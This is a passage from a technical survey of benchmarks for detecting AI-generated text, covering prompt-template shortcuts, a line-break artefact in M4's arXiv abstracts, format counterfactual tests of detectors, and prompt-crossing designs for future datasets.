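*C-HAT-Bench*, a Chinese benchmark by Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), also uses continuations from the first 30 tokens as its reference condition. It excludes outputs with leaked prompt text or leftover Markdown, as well as texts less than 0.6 or more than 1.4 times as long as the human source. It also includes texts generated with prompts at four levels of detail. The first level contains only the task. The second adds the key content of the human text, extracted by GPT-5.5. The third adds constraints typical of the domain, and the fourth adds a different human text from the same domain as a reference.

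Each level has its own fixed prompt format, so readers can see what results the benchmark would have produced with any one format alone.

| AUROC | Task only | Plus key content | Plus domain constraints | Plus reference text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-3B (trained) | 0.998 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.770 |
| SpecDetect (zero-shot) | 0.906 | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| Binoculars (zero-shot) | 0.867 | 0.794 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
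| OpenAI's RoBERTa (trained) | 0.482 | 0.483 | 0.487 | 0.494 |

BLOOMZ-3B was nearly perfect with the shortest prompt, the best of the 17 detectors, but fell well behind SpecDetect with any of the other three. Fourteen of the 17 detectors did worse at the third level than at the first. The human texts were the same throughout, so the changes come from the machine texts. More detailed prompts may produce texts closer to the human originals because they pass on more of the original content.

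RAID's prompts, which supply only a title, most closely resemble the first level. If English detectors behave the same way, RAID's scores may overstate how well detectors identify texts from people who give a model detailed notes. The comparison is indirect because the languages, models and most of the detectors differ.

The benchmark also has two rewriting prompts, one for light changes to the wording and one for deeper reorganisation. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.585 for light rewriting and 0.525 for deep rewriting, while the AUROC of ReMoDetect, a trained detector, rose from 0.730 to 0.800. A benchmark with a single rewriting template, like ARB, can't show this difference between detectors.

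### Control and coverage

Keeping the template fixed lets a benchmark's builder measure the effects of changing other things. RAID can show that a repetition penalty makes texts harder to detect, and ARB can show that Binoculars misses far more rewritten human texts than rewritten machine texts. Both results hold for the prompts that produced the texts. The differences are so large that they would probably hold for many other prompts too, but the benchmarks can't confirm this.

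A detection rate or a ranking of detectors is harder to generalize to other prompts. A detector that catches 99% of RAID's texts may catch far fewer when people phrase their requests differently. *C-HAT-Bench* shows that the best detector for one prompt may not be the best for another.

Benchmark builders can use more prompts and still isolate the model's effect, as long as the prompts don't change along with the model. Xia and colleagues, for example, gave all seven of their models the same six prompts. The drawback is that more prompts can take more computing time. Generating RAID with one template per domain and model type took 14,872 GPU hours, and generating a full set of texts for each of eight templates would take about eight times as long.

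A builder could instead divide the titles among the templates, using the same division for every model, without increasing the total number of texts. With 2,000 titles in a domain and eight templates, each template would get 250 titles. Every model would still answer the same requests, so the builder could still compare models. The builder could also keep two of the templates out of the training data and use their 500 titles to test whether a detector works on new prompts.

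## The arXiv subsets of M4: a shortcut that did not come from the prompt

Spreading titles over several templates weakens shortcuts that come from the prompt, but others can remain. M4 used eight prompts to generate scientific abstracts. Even so, Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that they could classify the arXiv abstracts in one of its successors with 99% accuracy by labeling texts with two spaces in a row as human and the rest as machine-generated. The human abstracts had kept the layout of the collection they came from, while the models had returned plain blocks of text.

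### M4 and the competitions built on it

For the arXiv part of M4, Wang and colleagues took 3,000 abstracts of at least 1,000 characters from a Kaggle dataset. Several models then wrote abstracts for the same titles. ChatGPT was given five different prompts and BLOOMz two, while davinci-003, Cohere and Dolly-v2 were given one each. Therefore, a cue that separates nearly all of these machine abstracts from the human ones is unlikely to come from a single template.

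Wang and colleagues warned that multiple newlines and bullet points could help detectors and discourage them from learning more general signals. They also examined their detectors with LIME, a method similar to SHAP, and concluded that the detectors relied on the distribution of words and had not overfitted to artifacts. But LIME usually works on text by removing words, so it would not have revealed the effect of a line break.

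Two competitions reused the data. *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov et al., 2024) extended M4 and attracted more than 120 teams to its English track. A year later, *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov et al., 2025), a competition at the COLING conference, combined an expanded M4 with HC3 and another large benchmark, MAGE. The training data for both competitions included arXiv abstracts, but neither English test set included any from M4. SemEval tested detectors on student essays, and the COLING competition used essays, peer reviews and several other kinds of text.

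### A classifier that never reads the words

Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined ten collections of scientific texts with a surface probe, a simple classifier that receives 27 measurements of each text but not its words.

| Group | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Size (4) | Characters, words, sentences, average sentence length |
| Word shape (4) | Average and spread of word length, variety of vocabulary, share of words used only once |
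| Punctuation (10) | Rates of punctuation marks per character |
| Formatting (4) | Rates of newlines, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes |
| Other (5) | Rates of digits, capitals, numbers, LaTeX commands and characters outside the basic ASCII set |

The probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each standardised measurement zⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

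P(machine) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b + w₁z₁ + … + w₂₇z₂₇)])

Voznyuk and Grabovoy fitted the weights on four fifths of each collection, tested them on the remaining fifth, and rotated the parts until every text had been tested. They repeated the procedure after normalising the format by replacing every newline or run of spaces with a single space, and curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones. For comparison, they trained a classifier on weighted counts of words and word pairs, which ignores spacing.

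| Collection | Probe, macro-F1 | Probe after normalisation, macro-F1 | Word counts, macro-F1 | Four formatting features alone, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4, arXiv | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.917 | 0.996 |
| SemEval, arXiv | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.880 | 0.997 |
| COLING, arXiv | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.916 | 0.943 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.822 |
| SemEval, peer reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.947 | 0.709 |
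| COLING, peer reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.708 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.961 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2, computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 0.547 |
| GPABench2, physics | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.999 | 0.524 |
| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.992 | 0.519 |

On the three arXiv subsets, the probe was nearly perfect until normalisation removed 0.20 to 0.27 from its score. Elsewhere, normalisation hardly mattered.

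Voznyuk and Grabovoy also compare the probe with the competitions' best scores, 97.5% accuracy at SemEval (from an unofficial entry; the official winner reached 96.9%) and a macro-F1 of 0.831 at COLING. This comparison is misleading because the entrants were scored on other kinds of text, such as student essays, where learning to look for arXiv's line breaks would not have helped a detector.

### Where the line breaks came from

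Every human abstract in the arXiv subsets of M4 and SemEval contains a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts. Every human abstract also contains a newline, as do 53% of M4's machine abstracts and 66% of SemEval's. The typical line is 76 characters long in a human abstract and about 480 in a machine abstract. The 76-character lines suggest that someone wrapped the human text for an 80-column display.

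The paper's abstract attributes the shortcut to extraction from PDF files. The line lengths and M4's source suggest instead that arXiv or Kaggle had already stored the abstracts with fixed line breaks. In either case the cause is data processing, and M4's builders could have removed the shortcut by formatting the human and machine abstracts the same way. The problem is partly fixed in the COLING data, where double spaces are about equally rare in both classes, but newlines still occur in 91% of human abstracts and 26% of machine ones.

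These line breaks may also explain why the classifier in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* relied heavily on the number of paragraphs in the COLING data. The researchers counted every line break as the start of a new paragraph. Human texts that the classifier recognised correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, compared with one for those it mistook for machine texts. An abstract of 1,300 characters, wrapped every 76 characters, would count as 17 or 18 paragraphs. The study doesn't break the figures down by source, so other texts with many short lines could have contributed. The researchers call the paragraph count a formatting artefact.

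M4's arXiv subset has another defect, which comes from how it was assembled. Its 15,000 human abstracts include only about 3,000 different texts, each stored once per model. A random split can therefore put copies of one abstract in both the training and the test data. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy kept all copies of each abstract on the same side of the split, scores across the ten collections fell by only about 0.005 on average, so the duplicates did little to inflate them.

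### Clean formatting, different words

GPABench2 and CHEAT show that clean formatting guarantees little. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) introduced GPABench2, a large collection of academic abstracts. Its computer science and physics parts each have 50,000 human abstracts and 200,000 that ChatGPT produced from four prompt templates per task. *CHEAT* has 15,395 human abstracts on computer science and 35,304 by ChatGPT. According to the survey *Detecting ChatGPT* (2023), CHEAT's builders had ChatGPT write some abstracts from a title and keywords, had it polish human abstracts for others, and made a third set by mixing human and polished sentences. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used only abstracts written from scratch.

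In both collections, the formatting features alone did little better than chance, but word counts separated the classes almost perfectly. The probe also did well, mainly because of the gap in average word length that Voznyuk and Grabovoy consider a real difference in style.

That may be right, but ChatGPT wrote all the machine abstracts from a few templates, so their data can't rule out the prompt as a cause.

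### Changing the layout and keeping the words

The probe shows that a collection contains a shortcut, but not that any particular detector uses it. To test whether a detector does, Voznyuk and Grabovoy reformat a machine text to match the human texts and check whether the detector classifies it differently. They call the reformatted text a format counterfactual.

They first strip the text of its formatting, using the same steps as normalisation. They then impose either the human formatting profile, θ_H, or the machine profile, θ_M. Each profile records the line lengths in its half of the collection and how often that half has double spaces after sentences, curly quotation marks and long dashes. To impose θ_H, a program breaks the lines at lengths drawn from the human texts and adds the other features at the human rates.

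An edit is allowed only if it leaves every letter and digit in place. A program can check this by deleting all other characters from both versions and comparing what remains.

Some detectors might change their classification after any formatting edit, so the test also needs a control. As the control, Voznyuk and Grabovoy impose θ_M on the same machine text. This is the same kind of edit, but it doesn't make the text look more human.

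The Artifact Reliance Score (ARS) uses only the machine texts that the detector originally caught, a set called T_M:

ARS = share of T_M labelled human after imposing θ_H

ARS_plc = share of T_M labelled human after imposing θ_M

ARS_net = ARS − ARS_plc

A further measure, Δ_net, uses every machine text, whether or not the detector caught it. It is the average fall in the detector's machine score s under human formatting, minus the average fall under the placebo. The original score appears in both averages and cancels out, which leaves

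Δ_net = average of [s(text with θ_M) − s(text with θ_H)]

Here is an invented example with six machine texts and a detector that labels a text as machine-written if it scores at least 0.5.

| Text | Original score | Human formatting | Machine formatting (placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
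| F | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The detector originally catches A, B, C and D. Human formatting makes it miss A, B and D, so ARS is 3/4. The placebo makes it miss only C, so ARS_plc is 1/4 and ARS_net is 0.50. The average score over all six texts is 0.51 with machine formatting and 0.31 with human formatting, so Δ_net is 0.20. Human formatting reverses half of the correct decisions after subtracting the placebo's reversals, but it lowers the average score by only a fifth of the scale.

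### What happened to three public detectors

Voznyuk and Grabovoy applied the test to three detectors that had not been trained on these collections: the HC3 detector, OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text, and RADAR. They used 500 machine-generated texts from each collection.

| arXiv subset | Measure | HC3 detector | GPT-2 detector | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | Machine texts caught | 36.6% | 51.2% | 33.4% |
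| | ARS_net | 0.579 | 0.230 | 0.054 |
| | Δ_net | 0.267 | 0.121 | −0.019 |
| SemEval | Machine texts caught | 31.8% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| | ARS_net | 0.453 | 0.343 | 0.177 |
| | Δ_net | 0.200 | 0.137 | −0.006 |
| COLING | Machine texts caught | 44.4% | 38.0% | 26.2% |
| | ARS_net | 0.423 | 0.347 | 0.115 |
| | Δ_net | 0.207 | 0.138 | 0.013 |

For the HC3 detector, changing the formatting reversed 42% to 58% of correct decisions beyond the placebo, and the average machine score fell by 0.20 to 0.27. The paper's abstract reports that re-wrapping reverses "20-27%" of a public detector's correct decisions, but those figures match the fall in the average score. The share of reversed decisions is about twice as high.

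The HC3 detector detected only 183 of M4's 500 machine abstracts, so an ARS_net of 0.579 means about 106 extra reversals, or 21% of all 500.

RADAR's results show why Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat Δ_net as their main measure. On SemEval's abstracts, RADAR's ARS_net was 0.177, but its average score barely changed. ARS covers only the texts that a detector caught, which may be an unusual group if the detector is weak. Δ_net also includes texts whose scores rose after the edit, and by that measure RADAR did not rely on this kind of formatting.

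The HC3 detector's result fits its behaviour on RAID, where inserting blank lines also made it much more likely to label machine text as human.

The effect runs in only one direction. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave human texts the machine formatting, none of the three detectors changed more than 2% of its correct decisions. So removing the line breaks from a human-written essay adds little risk that these detectors will flag it as machine-written. But wrapping the lines of a machine-written abstract could sometimes help it escape detection.

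### A collection with the cue reversed

An ARS_net above zero could also result from looking only at texts that the detector caught. IDMGSP is a useful check on this. It pairs the introductions of arXiv papers with introductions by five text generators, including GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Newlines appear in 24% of its machine texts and in none of its human texts.

If the HC3 detector uses line breaks as a sign of human authorship, the machine profile should now cause more reversals than the human one, and it did. Imposing the machine profile reversed 41.8% of the detector's correct decisions, compared with 7.9% for the human profile, so ARS_net was −0.339. Δ_net was also negative, at −0.171 (confidence interval −0.206 to −0.138). On CHEAT, where the two profiles hardly differ, Δ_net was close to zero. Any bias from selecting the caught texts should push the score upwards, so it can't easily explain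 the negative values.

### Why some models cannot see the line breaks

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into units. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps newlines and repeated spaces, but DeBERTa-v3's, which uses SentencePiece, discards newlines and collapses repeated spaces. DeBERTa-v3 therefore receives the same input whether or not an abstract is wrapped. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both models on each arXiv subset.

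| Macro-F1 on the same subset | RoBERTa | DeBERTa-v3 | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4, arXiv | 0.996 | 0.687 | 0.917 |
| SemEval, arXiv | 0.997 | 0.711 | 0.880 |
| COLING, arXiv | 0.995 | 0.773 | 0.916 |

A ranking of detectors on these subsets therefore partly reflects their tokenizers. But the table doesn't show that the abstracts are hard to tell apart without the line breaks. DeBERTa did worse than simple word counts, which can't use line breaks either. In M4, XLM-RoBERTa reached 99.0% accuracy on ChatGPT's arXiv abstracts, although its tokenizer is also based on SentencePiece. DeBERTa may have needed better training, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy acknowledge that a larger or better-tuned model might have scored higher.

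The difference between tokenizers could have affected the COLING competition. The winning team, from the detection company Advacheck, where Voznyuk works, used DeBERTa-v3 and reached a macro-F1 of 0.831, compared with 0.734 for the organisers' RoBERTa baseline. The baseline's accuracy fell from 96.2% on development texts from the same sources as its training data to 74.9% on the test set. Line breaks may have contributed to that drop, along with the new domains and models. But line breaks can't have been decisive for every team, because the third-placed entry also used RoBERTa and scored 0.828.

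### Normalising before training

To test how training on the shortcut affects detectors, Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of the ten collections and tested it on the other nine. They left out test texts that nearly duplicated a training text.

The detectors trained on arXiv subsets gave the same label to every text in the four "format-clean" collections, which appear to be CHEAT, the two parts of GPABench2, and IDMGSP. Their macro-F1 was therefore 0.333. Doughman and colleagues' arXiv-trained detector had a similar result.

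M4's own results contain a similar failure. RoBERTa trained on davinci-003's arXiv abstracts labelled nearly every text from Wikipedia and Reddit as machine-written, including about nine in ten of the human ones. A detector that used line breaks as a sign of human writing would make this error. Wang and colleagues attributed the poor transfer from arXiv to the distinctive style of academic papers. However, RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT's arXiv abstracts reached 91.5% accuracy on Wikipedia and 95.9% on Reddit, so it must have learned more than line breaks. Perhaps the shortcut matters most when the machine texts are otherwise hard to recognise.

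Normalising the format before training raised the average macro-F1 of the arXiv-trained detectors on the four clean collections from 0.333 to 0.652. The gain was largest for the COLING subset (0.41) and smallest for M4 (0.20). DeBERTa's results hardly changed, as expected, because its input never included the line breaks.

Over all ten collections, the benefit was much smaller.

| RoBERTa, average macro-F1 | Same collection | Other collections | Gap |
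|---|---|---|---|
| Original formatting | 0.981 | 0.662 | 0.320 |
| Normalised | 0.907 | 0.692 | 0.216 |

The gap shrank by a third, but about 70% of this came from lower scores on the training collection and only 30% from better transfer. The lower scores are a more accurate measure of the detector's ability, but they don't make it more useful. With a macro-F1 of 0.652 on new collections, the detector is still far from reliable, so line breaks were not the only obstacle to transfer.

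Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tried giving less weight to training texts that were easy for the probe to classify. Each text received a weight proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. On the arXiv subsets, p was around 0.99 for almost every text, so the detector had hardly anything left to learn from, and on SemEval's abstracts it predicted only one class. Overall, this reweighting did worse than normalisation alone.

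### What the probe can predict

The probe is cheap to run, so it would be useful if its score warned of trouble before anyone trained a detector. Voznyuk and Grabovoy ranked the ten collections by the probe's macro-F1 and by the HC3 detector's ARS_net, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of collections and dᵢ is the difference between a collection's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/990 = 0.939. Ranking the collections by the probe gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the detector's reliance on formatting.

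This calculation treats IDMGSP as the collection with the least reliance on formatting because its score is negative (−0.339), but the detector relied heavily on formatting there too, in the opposite direction. Ranking the collections by absolute score lowers the probe's correlation to 0.84 and raises the correlation for the four formatting features alone from 0.77 to 0.94. Those four features may therefore be the better warning sign, although ten collections and one detector are too few to be sure.

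The probe score did not predict how much a detector's performance would drop on other collections. Its correlation with the drop was −0.164, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation can be this weak even though the arXiv-trained detectors collapsed. The drop is averaged over the other nine collections, including two arXiv subsets where an arXiv-trained detector can still use its shortcut, and a detector trained on clean texts can transfer badly for unrelated reasons. A low probe score therefore does not guarantee that a detector will work on other collections.

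### Repetition in the wording

The probe would pick up some effects of a prompt. If a template makes a model write short texts, number its points or begin with "Here is a 10 sentence abstract:", the length of the texts or their rates of digits and punctuation will change. The probe could detect the difference, but its results wouldn't show whether the prompt, the model or the processing of the files caused it.

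The format counterfactual can't test for most prompt-made repetition, because it must leave every letter and digit in place. It could be extended to paragraph breaks and lists, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy suggest, but removing an opening phrase, a favourite word or a repeated order of ideas requires changing or moving words. They also say that no admissible edit exists for average word length.

The placebo is still useful for testing phrases. In their spoofing test, Dingfelder and Riess could also have added an unrelated sentence of the same length to see how much of the effect came from the opening phrase itself. Repeated structure or tone is harder to test this way because it's unclear what a comparable but neutral rewrite would look like.

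In *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024) judged datasets by randomly replacing words with synonyms or reordering sentences, then measuring how much a language model's numerical representation of each text changed. They consider a dataset poor if its human and machine texts change by very different amounts. HC3 had a larger difference than M4 after synonym replacement (0.264 against 0.107), and a fine-tuned detector scored above 0.98 on both. These measures can show that human and machine texts respond differently to editing, but not why, and none directly measures line breaks.

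The COLING competition provides some evidence about the effect of the prompt itself. For part of the multilingual test set, the organisers told the models to write more like people and to avoid formatting that would identify the text as machine-written. The second-placed team's accuracy was 75.9% on these texts and 84.0% on texts from ordinary prompts. The organisers' baseline scored 87.6% and 89.0%, and several lower-ranked teams did better on texts from the new prompts. The instructions changed both wording and formatting, so the results can't separate their effects.

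GPABench2 has four templates per task, which would allow a cross-prompt test. Because the formatting is already clean, a loss of accuracy would point to the wording. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* introduced a detector, CheckGPT, alongside the dataset. CheckGPT lost only a modest amount of accuracy under new prompts, so much of what separates ChatGPT's abstracts from human ones probably doesn't depend on a single template.

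## Learning to Rewrite and MAGE: varying the prompts by design

Some dataset builders vary their prompts by design, going further than GPABench2's four templates. *Learning to Rewrite* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compiled 200 prompts and drew one at random for each machine-generated text. *MAGE* (Yafu Li, Qintong Li and colleagues, 2023) used three types of prompt, which give a model different material to work from.

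| What varies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Refine this for me please"; "Please rewrite this content in your own words" |
| Tone | "Make this text more formal and professional"; "Make this text more casual and friendly" |
| Purpose | Rewrite a passage to bring out its key points |
| Named source | Write "a news article" under a given headline; write "an article for BBC News" under it |
| Task | Continue an article from its first 30 words; write one from its headline |

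In Park and colleagues' notation, rewording the request changes t, and adding a remark about tone changes a. Switching from a headline to the opening words changes x as well.

### Two hundred requests for a rewrite

Li and colleagues collected 200 human paragraphs from each of 21 domains, including news, legal documents, product reviews, religious texts and computer code. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each rewrote every paragraph, producing 16,800 machine texts from 4,200 human ones. All the prompts asked for a rewrite, but their phrasing and instructions varied slightly.

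Each prompt produced about 84 machine texts on average. Drawing prompts at random keeps any of them from being tied to one domain or model, but it can leave some unused in small groups. Each model had 200 draws from 200 prompts in a given domain, so the chance that a particular prompt never came up was (1 − 1/200)²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Shuffling the prompts and assigning them in order would have used each one exactly once in each such group.

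The paper's main subject is a detector based on rewriting. When a language model rewrites a passage, it tends to change human writing more than machine writing. If x is the passage and F(p, x) is the model's rewrite under a prompt p, their similarity is

D = 1 − Levenshtein(x, F(p, x)) / max(length of x, length of F(p, x))

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If a passage has 700 characters, its rewrite has 650 and the distance between them is 210, the similarity is 1 − 210/700 = 0.70. A high similarity suggests that a machine wrote the passage.

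RAIDAR, an earlier detector, uses an ordinary language model to rewrite each text and trains a simple classifier on the similarity scores between the texts and their rewrites. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the rewriting model itself, a small Llama 3, to change human texts more and machine texts less. After fine-tuning, the average similarity was 0.70 for human texts and 0.86 for machine texts.

### One prompt against 200

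To test the value of varied prompts, Li and colleagues built a parallel dataset with the same number of domains and models but only one prompt, "Rewrite this for me please." They trained RAIDAR on each dataset, without fine-tuning the rewriter, and tested both versions on texts from the varied prompts.

| AUROC on texts from varied prompts | Trained on one prompt | Trained on 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
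| Gemini 1.5 Pro as rewriter | 0.7302 | 0.7566 |
| Llama 3 8B as rewriter | 0.7888 | 0.7970 |

Li and colleagues conclude that varied prompts help a detector capture how machine texts are distributed in the real world. But they describe a 70/30 split between training and test data without mentioning whether they separated the prompts. The figures in the right-hand column are also identical to the averages in their main test, where training and test texts came from the same dataset. So the training and test sets apparently shared the 200 prompts, with about 59 training texts and 25 test texts per prompt.

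The detector trained on 200 prompts was therefore tested on familiar prompts, while most of them were new to the other detector. The result shows that training on the prompts used in the test helps slightly, but not that training on 200 prompts prepares a detector for a new one. The 0.008 gain with Llama could also be due to chance, since the figures come from a single run with about 60 human test texts per domain.

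RAIDAR is also an odd choice for this experiment, because its classifier uses the amount of rewriting and has little opportunity to learn the phrases a template tends to produce. If the classifier used logistic regression on a single similarity score, the choice of training data couldn't affect AUROC, as long as higher similarity made a machine label more likely in both cases. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the texts, which wouldn't change. The classifier must have used something more, perhaps several scores or a decision tree. A detector that reads the whole text, such as RoBERTa, might gain much more from varied prompts.

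Another result in the paper suggests that rewording one task isn't enough for such a detector. Li and colleagues trained a Llama 3 classifier directly on texts from the varied prompts. Its AUROC was 0.977 on their own test data but 0.143 on M4, which means it usually gave human texts a higher machine score than machine texts. Some feature that marked machine texts in the training data apparently marked human texts in M4. The difference in task may be responsible, since all the machine texts in the training data were rewrites, while M4's models often wrote from a title or question. But the two datasets also differ in models, domains and length, which could explain the result instead.

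### Three types of prompt, unevenly distributed

*MAGE* covers ten sources of human text, including Reddit arguments, Yelp reviews, BBC news and scientific abstracts. It gave all 27 models continuation prompts, which contain the first 30 words of a human text. Topical prompts instead supply a headline, question or other topic. Specified prompts add the source or the intended reader, such as by putting "Explain like I am 5 years old" before a question.

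Only the three OpenAI models received topical and specified prompts, because *MAGE* found that these models responded to them reliably. Both prompt types also required a source with titles or topics. Judging by the number of texts per source, the Yelp reviews, Wikipedia paragraphs and scientific abstracts appear to have only continuations.

| Prompts used in *MAGE* | Continuation | Topical | Specified |
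|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, seven sources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI models, other three sources | Yes | No | No |
| The other 24 models, all ten sources | Yes | No | No |

For 1,000 BBC articles, this design produces 27,000 continuations, 3,000 topical texts and 3,000 specified texts. Across all ten sources, continuations make up about 87% of the machine texts before filtering. The examples in the paper suggest that each type of prompt has one fixed wording per source.

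The gaps in the table affect one of *MAGE*'s main tests, in which a fine-tuned Longformer (a pretrained model for long texts) had to recognise text from models left out of its training data. Among the OpenAI texts, those from specified prompts were the hardest to detect. But once the OpenAI models were left out, the training data contained only continuations, so OpenAI's topical and specified texts were new to the detector in prompt type as well as model.

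Topical and specified texts are easier to compare with each other because they come from the same models and sources, and neither type was in the training data. The specified texts are harder to detect, presumably because their prompts also name the source or reader. *MAGE* attributes this to more detailed prompts making the texts more like human ones, which agrees with the later results from *C-HAT-Bench*.

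A further test used GPT-4, four new domains and newly written prompts. The Longformer's AUROC was 0.94, so much of what it had learned carried over despite all three changes. At its original threshold, it recognised 99% of the machine texts but only 52.5% of the human ones. The new prompts can't have changed the human texts, so the new domains are the likelier cause of the false positives. With an adjusted threshold, it recognised 84% of the machine texts and 89% of the human ones.

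### Every model with every prompt

Suppose a benchmark builder gives one prompt to model A and another to model B, then measures how many of each model's texts a detector catches. Because neither model received the other's prompt, a difference in detection rates could come from the models or from the prompts.

| Texts detected | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | Not generated |
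| Model B | Not generated | 70% |

As with RAID's chat and base models, the gap could come from the model, the prompt or both, and the builder can't tell which without generating the missing texts.

Using every prompt with every model is called crossing them. A crossed dataset also shows whether a change of prompt affects the models differently. Writing r for the detection rate, the difference is

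[r(A, 1) − r(A, 2)] − [r(B, 1) − r(B, 2)]

This is zero if switching prompts has the same effect on both models. Prompts need to be crossed with domains too. If only the news prompts ask for a formal tone, the builder can't separate the effect of formality from that of news. Missing combinations are also a problem for training. *MAGE* has no example of a LLaMA model writing a news article from a headline, so a detector trained on it can't learn what such an article looks like.

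Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, used a fully crossed design. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 answers per combination. An automated system rated the originality of each idea. They described the score of answer r, from model m under prompt p, as

Y = μ + αₘ + βₚ + (αβ)ₘₚ + ε

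Here μ is the overall average, αₘ and βₚ are the effects of the model and the prompt, (αβ)ₘₚ is the effect of their particular combination, and ε is the variation between repeated answers. The table shows how much of the total variance each part explains. The combination's share for the number of ideas is the remainder after subtracting the other three shares.

| Share of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
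|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated answers | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The same set of prompts can therefore greatly change one property of the output and barely change another. A prompt's effect also depends on the model, so its effect on one model is an imperfect guide to its effect on another.

### Different wording, similar answers

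The 36% for originality came mainly from prompts that changed what the model had to do. Haase and colleagues found higher scores when a prompt gave the model a highly creative persona, told it to avoid generic ideas or suggested fields to draw on. Using synonyms, reordering the information or adding spelling mistakes changed the scores little.

When a prompt banned titles and colons, 99.99% of the ideas contained no colon. The ban also unintentionally reduced the share of unique ideas by 5.9 percentage points, as the models converged on the same phrasings. If a benchmark used only this prompt, its machine texts would have almost no colons, and a surface probe could use their absence as a cue.

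*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested rewording more directly. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro answered each of 100 open-ended requests eight times. The study counted the distinct answers, treating two as equivalent if a reader of one would gain little from the other. Using a new paraphrase of the request for each answer was "only marginally effective" compared with repeating the same request. Showing a model its earlier answers and asking for a different one worked much better, raising variety to roughly that of eight human writers.

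This measure deliberately ignores differences in style, tone and length, so the paraphrases may have changed features that matter to a detector without increasing the count. Detection results are still consistent with the count. In *How You Prompt Matters!*, rewording the request changed the HC3 detector's scores on ChatGPT essays much less than adding a requirement did.

*AlienBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to measure the effect of wording with small samples. It scored the novelty of models' answers to five paraphrases of a request to describe a creature from another planet. Few pairs of paraphrases met its criterion for ranking the models in the same order. But each model gave only 10 answers per paraphrase, so random variation may explain part of the disagreement.

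The 200 prompts in *Learning to Rewrite* may therefore have produced far fewer than 200 recognisably different kinds of text. A benchmark builder can check a set of prompts in advance by generating a few hundred texts with each and training a classifier to guess which prompt produced each text. If the classifier can't tell two prompts' texts apart on titles it wasn't trained on, using both prompts probably adds little variety.

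### An illustrative design for 3,000 texts per domain

Suppose someone building a benchmark has 3,000 human-written news articles and wants machine-written versions from four models. The numbers in this example are made up, and no published benchmark uses exactly this design.

The builder writes 20 prompts by combining four kinds of material with five style options. Each prompt supplies a headline, a list of key points, an opening sentence or a short summary. It either leaves the style open or asks for text that is formal, conversational, for young readers or for specialists. The builder keeps the eight prompts for young readers and specialists for testing and uses the other 12 for training.

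Holding out whole prompt styles from training is important. If the training data included "write this for children" and the test data included "write this for young readers", the builder would learn little from the test about how the detector handles new kinds of request.

| Human articles | Prompts | Articles per prompt | Machine texts per model | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 12 training prompts | 200 | 2,400 | Training and development |
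| 600 | The same 12 prompts | 50 | 600 | Test on familiar prompts |
| The same 600 | 8 held-out prompts | 75 | 600 | Test on new prompts |

The builder randomly divides the articles among the prompts in the same way for all four models. The builder sets the detector's threshold using development texts from the training prompts, because adjusting it on the held-out prompts would make them part of the training.

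The two tests use the same 600 human articles, so apart from random variation, any difference in accuracy must come from the prompts. This requires generating 600 extra texts per model, 20% more than with one text per article.

Eight held-out prompts may seem a lot, but adding prompts improves the estimate more than adding articles. If detection rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation s, the uncertainty in the average detection rate q is roughly

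standard error = √[s²/k + q(1 − q)/n]

where k is the number of held-out prompts and n the number of machine texts. With s = 10 percentage points and q = 90%, eight prompts and 600 texts from one model give a standard error of 3.7 points. Ten times as many texts would reduce it only to 3.6, while using two prompts instead of eight would raise it to 7.2. The formula assumes unrelated prompts. These eight share two styles, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

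### Generating and checking the texts

*TEXTMACHINA* (Sarvazyan, González and Franco-Salvador, 2024) describes a tool that can do much of this work. The tool fills a template's slots with material from the human texts, such as summaries, names or opening sentences. Each configuration file holds one template, and the tool can combine the datasets from a directory of files. The builder in the example would need 20 files and would have to divide the articles among them.

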